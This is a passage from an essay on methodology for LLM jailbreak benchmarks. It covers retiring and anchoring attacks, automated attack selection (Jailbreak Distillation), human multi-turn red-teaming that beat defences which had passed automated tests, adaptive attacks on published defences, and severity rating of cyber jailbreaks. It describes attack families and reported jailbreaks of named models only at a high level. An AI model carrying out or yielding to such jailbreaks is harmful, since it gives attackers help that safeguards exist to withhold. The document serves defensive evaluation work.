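Model C looks safer than model D when the benchmark includes the fourth attack, but removing the attack reverses that order. A benchmark builder who tested the attack only on model C might conclude that it no longer works.

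### Reasons to keep old attacks

Removing attacks that fail on the strongest models would also remove some that still break weaker ones. Many attacks that fail on GPT-OSS-120B, for example, work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This matters most for open-weight models, because people can keep using old copies long after the developer releases a safer model.

Old attacks also reveal regressions. In Franco's tests, one-shot persuasion succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 but on 7.63% against the later Claude Fable 5.1. A builder who had retired the attack after the first result would have missed this rise, though Franco's newer attacker model may explain part of it.

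Such checks can be small. If the builder runs a retired attack on 50 seeds and investigates whenever two or more succeed, a true success rate of 7.63% would trigger an investigation about 90% of the time, and a true rate of 0.42% about 2% of the time, assuming independent trials and an accurate judge.

Old attacks also belong in a minimum-standard suite, where a score of zero on every model is a good result. Akhtar and colleagues likewise consider saturation desirable when it reflects real mastery of a task. The builder can keep this suite separate and score it pass or fail, so that old attacks don't lower the average that ranks current models.

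### A change of version, worked through

Suppose a suite has ten attacks. On one model, six each succeed 10% of the time and four never succeed. The builder replaces those four with new attacks that each succeed 40% of the time, and tests the same model again.

| Attacks | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Six that stay | 10% | 10% |
| Four others | 0% | 40% |
| Mean of all ten | 6% | 22% |

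The score has more than tripled, although the model is the same. The six attacks that appear in both versions of the suite are the anchor attacks, which link the two versions. Their average is still 10%, so the increase came from the change to the suite.

Now suppose the developer releases a new model. The anchors succeed on it 15% of the time, the new attacks succeed 45% of the time, and the four retired attacks still fail. Running both models on both suites gives four scores:

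| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6% | 22% |
| New model | 9% | 27% |

Someone who saw only the old model's published score of 6% and the new model's 27% would conclude that the new model was far weaker. But the old model scores 22% on the new suite, so by this comparison 16 of the 21 points come from the harder suite and 5 from the model. The new model scores 9% on the old suite, which instead puts 18 points down to the suite and 3 to the model. The two splits differ because the new attacks are better at exposing the new model's weakness. Both are valid, so the builder should publish all four scores.

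Anchors can mislead if developers train on them, because a new model might resist all six while becoming weaker against every other attack. The builder can reduce this risk by choosing anchors from several families, keeping some of them private, and examining the change in each one's success rate separately. Anchors also need starting success rates far enough from 0% and 100% to show both improvements and declines in robustness.

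Re-running old models is a more direct check, but the builder needs continued access to them. Maple and colleagues selected ten models for MLCommons v1.0 and lost two before finishing because the hosting company changed its catalogue. Saving the weights of a few open models avoids this problem. Saving every response also helps, because a new judge can score old responses after the model becomes unavailable.

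### Why the MLCommons gap fell

The average MLCommons resilience gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but, as Maple and colleagues caution, this isn't direct evidence of safer models, because too much else changed between versions.

The choice of models alone could account for a fall of this size. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5. The gap would have risen slightly since version 0.5 if the benchmark had included only the three smaller models, and fallen to about zero if it had included only the larger ones. Neither result would show whether any particular model had improved.

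A proper comparison would require running some of the version 0.5 models on the version 1.0 suite and some of the version 1.0 models on the version 0.5 suite, then scoring all the responses with the same judge. If MLCommons has kept the old responses, it could start by scoring them with the new judge.

The same problem is likely to recur in version 1.1. Maple and colleagues plan to draw seeds from a different set of prompts, redesign the judge, expand the attacks and change how they select models. Each change addresses a weakness, but together they will make the new scores incomparable with the old ones unless MLCommons runs part of version 1.0 alongside version 1.1. It is well placed to do so because all eight models have downloadable weights.

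### Renewing a suite with Jailbreak Distillation

Replacing attacks by hand takes time. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automate much of the work by generating far more attack prompts than they need and keeping the best. Their single-turn version works as follows.

1. They take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench as seeds.
2. They apply four existing attacks to every seed, using four small development models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. This produces a large pool of finished prompts.
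3. They test the prompts on the development models and count how many of the four each prompt breaks.
4. A selection rule picks 500 prompts from the pool.
5. They send the same 500 prompts to every evaluation model, none of which helped to build the benchmark.

To update the benchmark, the builder adds new attacks or development models and reruns the process. The compute-intensive attacks run only while the builder is creating the suite, so testing another model takes just 500 prompts.

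Zhang and colleagues compared several selection rules on ten evaluation models. They define effectiveness as the average attack success rate across those models, and separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Selection rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Seeds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that break the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
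| Best prompts for each seed in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| One prompt per seed, then the most successful of the rest | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

Choosing the prompts that break the most development models raised effectiveness by almost 29 points over random selection. But it also reduced the number of model pairs the benchmark could separate, from 39 of 45 to 32. When most prompts break most models, the models' scores can't differ much. The third rule looks like a better choice for ranking models, since it separates 38 pairs and includes every seed.

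In a further test, Zhang and colleagues extended the most effective benchmark to 13 evaluation models, and ten had a higher ASR than the development models' average. They write that all 13 exceeded 60%, but elsewhere they report 7.0% for a variant of Llama 3 8B. The prompts clearly transfer to many models, though perhaps not to all.

### What selecting for success does to comparisons

A suite with a lower success rate can be better at comparing models. One of the older collections that Zhang and colleagues tested, a set of role-play templates, had an effectiveness of only 27.4%, yet it separated 34 pairs of models, two more than the most effective new benchmark. A builder who retired those templates for their low average would have lost some ability to rank models.

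Selection also favours weaknesses that the development models share. A prompt that breaks all four models ranks above a prompt that breaks only one of them, even if the second prompt exploits a serious flaw in some evaluation model. A model with an unusual weakness may therefore look safer than it is. The most effective set also leaves out 22.5% of the seeds, so it tests fewer kinds of request than the full set of seeds would.

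Comparing versions is even harder. Effectiveness rose as Zhang and colleagues added development models and attacks, so an unchanged model would tend to score worse on an updated benchmark. Even if the update is automatic, the builder still needs anchor attacks or repeated tests of old models.

The order of the models is more stable than their scores. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new benchmark without any of the original prompts, its ranking of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822 with the original ranking, which means that 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This is encouraging for a builder who wants to replace leaked prompts. However, both benchmarks drew on the same attacks and seeds, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would stay similar if the attack families changed.

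Zhang and colleagues also checked for bias towards models related to the development models. They removed the Llama models from development and retested two other Llama models, then did the same for Gemma. The success rates fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. They found no evidence of significant bias, although all four rates fell, as they would if there were bias. Using fewer development models might also have lowered the rates, and the check can't separate the two causes.

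### Retiring a whole benchmark

Sometimes replacing a few attacks isn't enough, and the whole benchmark has to be retired. Scale AI marked its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard "Deprecated (as of January 2025)" and now lists it among its legacy leaderboards. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote its 1,000 prompts, and Scale ranked models by how many of their responses were seriously harmful. The red-teamers had trained mostly on Llama 2 13B Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale acknowledged that this could have helped those models if their developers had learned from past attacks, or hurt them if the red-teamers knew their weaknesses.

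Keeping the page online lets readers still find out what an old score meant. But the label gives only a date, not the reason for retirement, which affects how people should treat past results. If the best models had stopped failing, the earlier scores would remain valid. If the prompts had leaked into training data, only scores from before the leak would be reliable. If Scale had found faults in its definitions of harm, every score would be in doubt.

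*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that would answer these questions. The builder regularly checks the benchmark for problems such as saturation, leaked data, labelling errors and assumptions that no longer hold. To retire it, the builder publishes a report that gives the reason, identifies the parts that remain valid, explains how to interpret past results and suggests a replacement if one exists. The builder then posts a notice wherever the benchmark first appeared and contacts its main users.

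A benchmark can be retired partly or fully. Removing leaked prompts may be enough if the rest of the benchmark is sound, but a benchmark built on an outdated assumption may need to be retired entirely. For example, a single-turn jailbreak suite would need to be fully retired for testing a product that now works only through long conversations, but not for testing single-turn chatbots.

Builders may be slow to retire a benchmark because their reputation depends on it, and developers have little reason to abandon one their models do well on. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose letting governments, industry panels and other outside groups declare a benchmark retired, with an appeals process for builders who disagree.

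### A maintenance schedule

A builder should write the rules for changing a suite before seeing which models would benefit. One workable schedule reviews the suite every six months, with these triggers:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A new attack breaks recent development models where existing attacks in its family fail | Add it to the next version |
| An attack fails on every current target in two reviews, and its code still works on an older model | Move it to the regression set |
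| Two attacks break mostly the same prompts on several models | Keep the one that separates models better |
| The judge performs badly on an attack's responses | Suspend the attack until a better judge is available |
| A retired attack succeeds at least twice on 50 seeds | Run it on all the seeds |
| The best models are no longer distinguishable | Add harder attacks or more seeds |
| Prompts leak | Replace them and mark later scores on the old version |

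If a dangerous new attack appears between reviews, the builder can test it immediately and publish the result separately. If the builder added it to the current version, models tested before and after the change would have scores under the same version number but from different sets of attacks. This problem arises more often on the public leaderboard that Fang and colleagues run, because it accepts new attacks continuously. They plan versioned releases with regression tests to keep historical scores comparable.

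Every score should carry the suite's version number. The builder increases the first part of the number when scores stop being comparable and the second part for corrections that barely affect scores. Under this rule, the planned MLCommons 1.1 would be version 2.0. The record for each version lists the attacks, their settings, the seeds, the judge, the development models and the exact target versions, with a reason for every change. If the attacks are secret, the public record can list their code names and attack families instead.

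The builder runs the old and new suites together for at least one review, using the same judge for both. The models tested should include several from the previous round, both strong and weak, because the new suite may be harder than the old one for some models but not others. The builder publishes both sets of scores and retires the old suite only after explaining any large changes in the ranking.

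The archive holds the code, finished prompts, responses, verdicts and human labels for every version, along with the weights of a few open reference models. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend planning for the archive when the benchmark begins and naming someone to handle access requests. Retired attacks can still break older models, so the builder should restrict access to these attacks as carefully as to current ones.

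## Whether a suite can represent real attackers

Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know what would happen outside the test. Builders encourage them to infer this from the score when they say their suite represents real attackers. That claim can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | What the builder claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The suite's attacks resemble what people do now, in similar proportions | Records of real attempts, with a known chance of each attempt entering the records |
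| Coverage | The suite includes every kind of attack that people could use | An inventory of possible attacks, and evidence that a model which resists one attack of a kind resists the others |
| Bound | No attacker would do better than the suite's best attack | A proof, or a search at least as thorough as any attacker's |

A suite of public role-play templates might closely match what most people type and still contain far weaker attacks than a skilled attacker would use. An attack that takes a month of computing could reveal a lot about a model's worst-case behavior even if no criminal would use it.

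### Sampling what attackers do now

To sample real attacks, builders must choose a unit to count, such as attempts or attackers. If one person runs a script that sends 10,000 prompts and a hundred others send ten each, that person makes 91% of the attempts but is one of 101 attackers. Builders also need a record to sample from, and every available record over-represents some attacks.

Researchers tend to publish techniques that are new and that a program can run on a standard set of requests. Simply rephrasing a question until the model complies doesn't merit a paper, so it is probably much more common in practice than in the literature.

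Prompts from public forums are closer to everyday use, but they come from people who chose to share them. Someone planning a fraud has a good reason to keep a prompt private, because a developer who sees it can block it. A prompt can also stay popular after it stops working. For example, the popular template in JailbreakBench worked on only one of four models.

Red-team competitions attract many more people than a research team could hire. Gray Swan (2026) uses an online arena with more than 23,000 red-teamers to spot new techniques for its benchmarks. But unlike real attackers, competitors have permission to attack, so they can fail repeatedly without losing an account. They also score points for any response that meets the rules, whereas a criminal needs instructions that work.

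Professional red-teamers are an even narrower group. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024), a Scale AI study, used experienced testers who were all university-educated native English speakers and American or Canadian nationals. Its results may well lack attacks that depend on other languages. Li and colleagues also removed many successful conversations about biology, chemistry and hacking before publishing the dataset, so a benchmark builder who sampled from it would have little evidence about attacks in those fields.

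Developers' misuse reports describe people who tried to cause harm, so they are the most relevant record of real attackers. However, they include only attempts that the developer detected and decided to disclose. They also leave out anyone who downloaded a model and ran it privately, which is a serious gap for a benchmark such as MLCommons v1.0 that tests downloadable models.

Uneven detection can change a score a great deal. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 real attempts use role-play and 400 use a long conversation that gradually becomes harmful. The developer detects half of the role-play attempts and a tenth of the conversations, so its report covers 300 role-play attempts and 40 conversations. Role-play then makes up 88% of the reported attempts, compared with 60% of the real ones. If 5% of all role-play attempts and 40% of all the conversations succeed against a model, its true failure rate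 is 19%, but a suite weighted by the report would put it at about 9%.

A builder with two records can make a rough estimate of how much both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one record contains $n_1$ techniques, the other contains $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If 60 techniques appear in forums, 40 in misuse reports and 20 in both, the estimated total is 120. The two records together contain 80 distinct techniques, so about 40 would be missing. The method assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make a technique more likely to appear in the other. Popular techniques probably break that assumption, which would make the estimate too low.

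Even a good sample goes out of date, because attackers respond to defences. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a warning from Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A sample also depends on the model being attacked. People who succeed with a public template on a weak model have no reason to try anything harder, so their attempts are poor evidence of what they would do against a strong one.

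The builder can still make a limited claim, such as "The suite's proportions match the attempts that this developer detected between January and June 2026."

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Coverage and worst-case claims run into an asymmetry between finding a weakness and finding none. If $S$ is the suite, $A$ is the set of all possible attacks and $r_a$ is the success rate of attack $a$ on a model, then

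$$\max_{a \in S} r_a \;\le\; \sup_{a \in A} r_a$$

The best result in the suite is a lower bound on the best result that any attacker could achieve. A single success proves that the model has a weakness. If every attack in the suite fails, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't limit how well another attacker could do. The builder has learned only that those attacks failed with the effort put into them.

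The success does have to be real rather than an error by the judge. One harmful answer also doesn't show that the attack works reliably or on other requests.

A benchmark tries attacks one at a time, whereas cryptographers can sometimes make a stronger claim because they define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including those whose methods nobody has thought of. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences on models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can only show that serious attempts to break it failed.

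How much a failed attempt should reassure anyone depends on how often the suite finds weaknesses that exist. Call this probability $d$, and let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has a weakness which a real attacker could find. If the suite finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{weakness} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Nasr and colleagues provide rough values for $d$. On a selected set of scenarios, human red-teamers collectively succeeded every time, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and static attacks never did. If a builder starts with $p$ at 50% and a method with $d=0.69$ fails, $p$ falls to about 24%, but if a method with $d=0$ fails, $p$ stays at 50%. These scenarios involved malicious instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads, not users jailbreaking a chatbot, so the values may not apply to a jailbreak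 suite.

A coverage claim also assumes that attacks in the same family succeed and fail together. The builder can test this by keeping several attacks from each family out of the suite and running them afterwards. If a model resists the role-play attacks in the suite but not the ones held back, the suite doesn't represent the role-play family. The held-back attacks should come from different people, since attacks written by one person may be similar.

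### When people attacked defences that had passed automated tests

Li and colleagues tested whether good results against automated attacks predict good results against human attackers. They asked red-teamers to break four research defences from 2024, all applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 240 requests from HarmBench.

Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window. They could hold a conversation of any length and choose one of three settings for output randomness, but could not see the model's internals or write the beginning of its reply. If the first red-teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried. GPT-4o then filtered the approved responses to reduce false positives.

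The reported success rates of automated attacks against these defences were in the single digits. The red-teamers' headline success rate was more than 70%, but it doesn't apply to all four defences. They succeeded on 169 of 240 requests (70.4%) against CYGNET and on fewer against RR, so their rate against RR was at most 70.0%.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three defences whose models they could download. They counted a request as broken if any of the six worked, which favours the automated attacks. The human success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher.

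The threat models differed, so the study doesn't show that people are better than programs at the same task. The automated attacks used one message each, whereas 91.62% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests needed more than one. But two of the automated attacks used the model's internals, which the red-teamers couldn't see. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. To separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations, they suggest restricting red-teamers to one message.

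For a benchmark builder, the order of the defences matters as much as the size of the gap. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against human attackers. This comparison is less controlled than the others because CYGNET's automated results came from its developers' own tests, but it suggests that a static suite's ranking may not predict which model people will find harder to break. The absolute rates describe defences on an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a current model could do much better or fail in other ways.

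Human testing doesn't give an upper bound either. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked the red-teamers to recover biological knowledge that an earlier team had tried to remove from a model. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues lifted it and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The success rate was still lower than on any of the HarmBench defences, though the rates are hard to compare because the questions and grading differed. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the subject, in which case a biologist might have recovered more.

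### What a suite of public techniques can establish

A supporter of static suites could reply that most attackers are people who try what they find on the web, not researchers or professional red-teamers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI built some of its successful attacks from material that a person could find on public forums and in code repositories in about fifteen minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that also includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

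This reply is right about models that fail. If public techniques can break a model, people with little skill or money can break it too, and the builder can know that without data on how many people currently use those techniques.

The reply is weaker as a claim about what attackers do. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* describes the leaderboard as a test against the attacks "most likely to be used", but attacks that are easy to find aren't necessarily widely used. FAR.AI's software also rewrites public techniques and combines them at random, which few people who find attacks by searching online would do. The finished attacks are therefore not typical of real attackers, though the individual techniques may be.

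It is weaker still for models that pass. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 attackers use only public techniques and always fail, while the other 50 develop their own and succeed 40% of the time. A suite of public techniques would correctly predict the result for the 950 but miss all 20 successes. Those 20 attackers could also do more damage than the 950 would have done if they had succeeded, because people who can develop an attack may be better able to use what they get from the model.

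Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models on which FAR.AI's suite found no universal jailbreak, are an example of this gap. AI Frontiers reports that someone used a jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged, narrow cyber jailbreak. Neither report contradicts FAR.AI's result, since a narrow jailbreak wouldn't count as a universal one and an attacker may have used methods outside the suite. But if the reports are accurate, someone could still jailbreak at least one of the two models.

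FAR.AI makes a weaker claim, calling its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". On that reading, a pass means that attackers need something better than the listed techniques. Some will give up, others will switch to a weaker model, and the rest will look for a better attack. How much harm the defence prevents depends on how many do each, which the suite can't measure.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework

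So far, each successful attack has counted the same. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that FAR.AI's results shouldn't be read as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. If builders could rate severity, they might be able to weight the suite by real risk instead of by the number of attacks.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to rank successful jailbreaks so that organisations can fix the worst ones first. It gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware explains these scores in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* as follows.

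| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models or tools offer | The model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
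| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores to produce a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the others can change it. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic might score 0 for capability gain, because criminals can already buy that service. In an ordinary benchmark, the same response would count as much as help with an attack that no other tool could carry out.

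The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. Tom's Hardware finds version 1.0 strikingly similar to a draft that Anthropic published in July, which also uses four factors and a baseline that changes as other tools improve.

### Could these ratings weight a suite?

The obvious method is to give each attack a weight $w_a$ based on its rating and calculate

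$$\text{weighted ASR} = \frac{\sum_a w_a r_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

This requires the builder to turn ratings into quantities, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose that a suite has two attacks, with severity levels of 1 and 3:

| Attack | Level | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Second | 3 | 10% | 18% |
| Weighted ASR, weights 1 and 3 | | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| Weighted ASR, weights 1 and 25 | | 11.2% | 17.7% |

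Model F looks safer if the builder uses the levels themselves as weights, but Model E does if they treat each level as five times as serious as the one below. Anthropic intends its bands to work more like the second weighting, with each step "several times more serious than the last", but that phrase doesn't specify whether the multiplier should be three or ten.

A rating also applies only to a jailbreak on a particular model. The same role-play might get expert hacking help from a strong model and useless code from a weak one. If it fails on a third model, there is no capability gain to rate. Giving the attack one weight for all three models ignores these differences, but if the weight varies by model, the scores are hard to compare.

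The moving baseline makes scores hard to compare over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have received a high rating if it had led a model to discover the flaw when no other tool could. Today the same response would receive a zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Lowering the rating makes sense for deciding what to fix, but a benchmark that updated its weights this way could report an improvement in a model that hadn't changed. Builders would have to use a single baseline date for each version of the suite.

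Anthropic gives the highest score for ease of discovery to any technique that is already public, so this factor would do little to distinguish attacks in a suite assembled from public sources. The suite's builder can also raise a private attack's score by publishing it, which makes it easier to discover.

Most importantly, none of the four factors records how many people use a jailbreak. If $n_a$ is the number of attempts with attack $a$ over some period and $h_a$ is the average harm from a success, then

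$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_a n_a\, r_a\, h_a$$

A benchmark can estimate $r_a$. The framework's severity scores may help with $h_a$, although they measure the attacker's gain rather than the resulting damage. Ease of deployment and discovery might be related to $n_a$, but confirming this would require the same usage data as building a representative sample. The framework also has no obvious way to rate hazards such as suicide or defamation, where the concern isn't a gain in technical capability.

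Other rating systems have the same gap. The formula in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, 30% to whether it adapts to other topics, 30% to the quality of the output and none to use by attackers. Using this formula to weight a suite would also be partly circular, because attacks that had already broken many models would count for more.

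The ratings are better suited to describing successful attacks after the test. A builder could report that 30 attacks worked on a model, that 26 of them offered nothing beyond existing tools, and that one gave a novice expert-level help. This answers Shah's objection without reducing the results to one weighted score.

### Pairing a fixed suite with open-ended testing

A fixed suite makes models comparable, and open-ended testing can find weaknesses that the suite misses. A benchmark needs both to support claims about real attackers. The builder should run the fixed suite on every model first, then give a team of people and an adaptive search program the same budget for each model.

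The people on the team should know how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for industry laboratories, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once the secret gets out. The team should also be free to hold long conversations with the model. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. For technical hazards, the team should include a subject expert.

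Human testing is labor-intensive. Repeating Li and colleagues' procedure on 240 requests could take up to 360 hours per model, if three people used their full half hour on every request. A smaller test might draw 40 requests at random and give two people 30 minutes each per request, for a maximum of 40 hours. If they broke 12 of the 40, the success rate would be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. If they broke none, the true rate could still be as high as 7.2%. That limit would apply only to similar requests and to people with similar skill and time.

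The same people should test every model, but in different orders, because they will learn as they go. The log should include failures and the time spent on each request. Li and colleagues report that successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, but such averages leave out every attempt that ran out of time. Publishing the share of requests broken within 5, 15 and 30 minutes is more informative, and also shows whether testers were still succeeding when the test stopped.

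The builder can also use the open-ended results to estimate how much the fixed suite misses. If red-teamers find 20 separate weaknesses and the suite had already exposed eight of them, the suite's detection rate is about 40% for weaknesses that these red-teamers can find. This gives the builder an estimate of $d$ from their own benchmark. Successful attacks can then become candidates for the next version of the suite.

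The two results should stay separate. If a model scores 0% on the suite and 30% in the human test, the 15% average would describe neither kind of attacker.

### How to word each result

A claim should name the attacks, the effort and the model version so that readers can see its limits. FAR.AI says it found no universal jailbreak on its two strongest models "within the scope of our testing", which is accurate as long as the scope is stated nearby. Gray Swan's results for hidden instructions are easier to quote correctly because the measure includes the number of tries. Its tracker reports how often an attacker compromised a model within 15 attacks.

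The figures below are invented.

| Result | Wording that the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed suite succeeds 12% of the time | "Model X gave harmful responses to 12% of the attacked prompts in version 2.0, with one try each." | "Twelve per cent of real attacks on model X succeed." |
| The fixed suite finds nothing | "None of the 40 attacks in version 2.0 worked on model X." | "Model X is jailbreak-proof." |
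| A red-teamer succeeds | "One tester jailbroke model X in 14 minutes, and two reviewers confirmed that the response was harmful." | "Model X is less safe than model Y", if nobody made the same effort on Y |
| Open-ended testing finds nothing | "Two testers who knew the defences spent 40 hours on 40 requests and found no jailbreak." | "Model X would withstand a determined attacker." |
| The builder weights the suite by reported misuse | "The weights reflect attempts that one developer detected in the first half of 2026." | "The score reflects the real threat." |

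Each statement about a hosted model also needs the date of the test, because a developer can change the filters around a model without changing its name.
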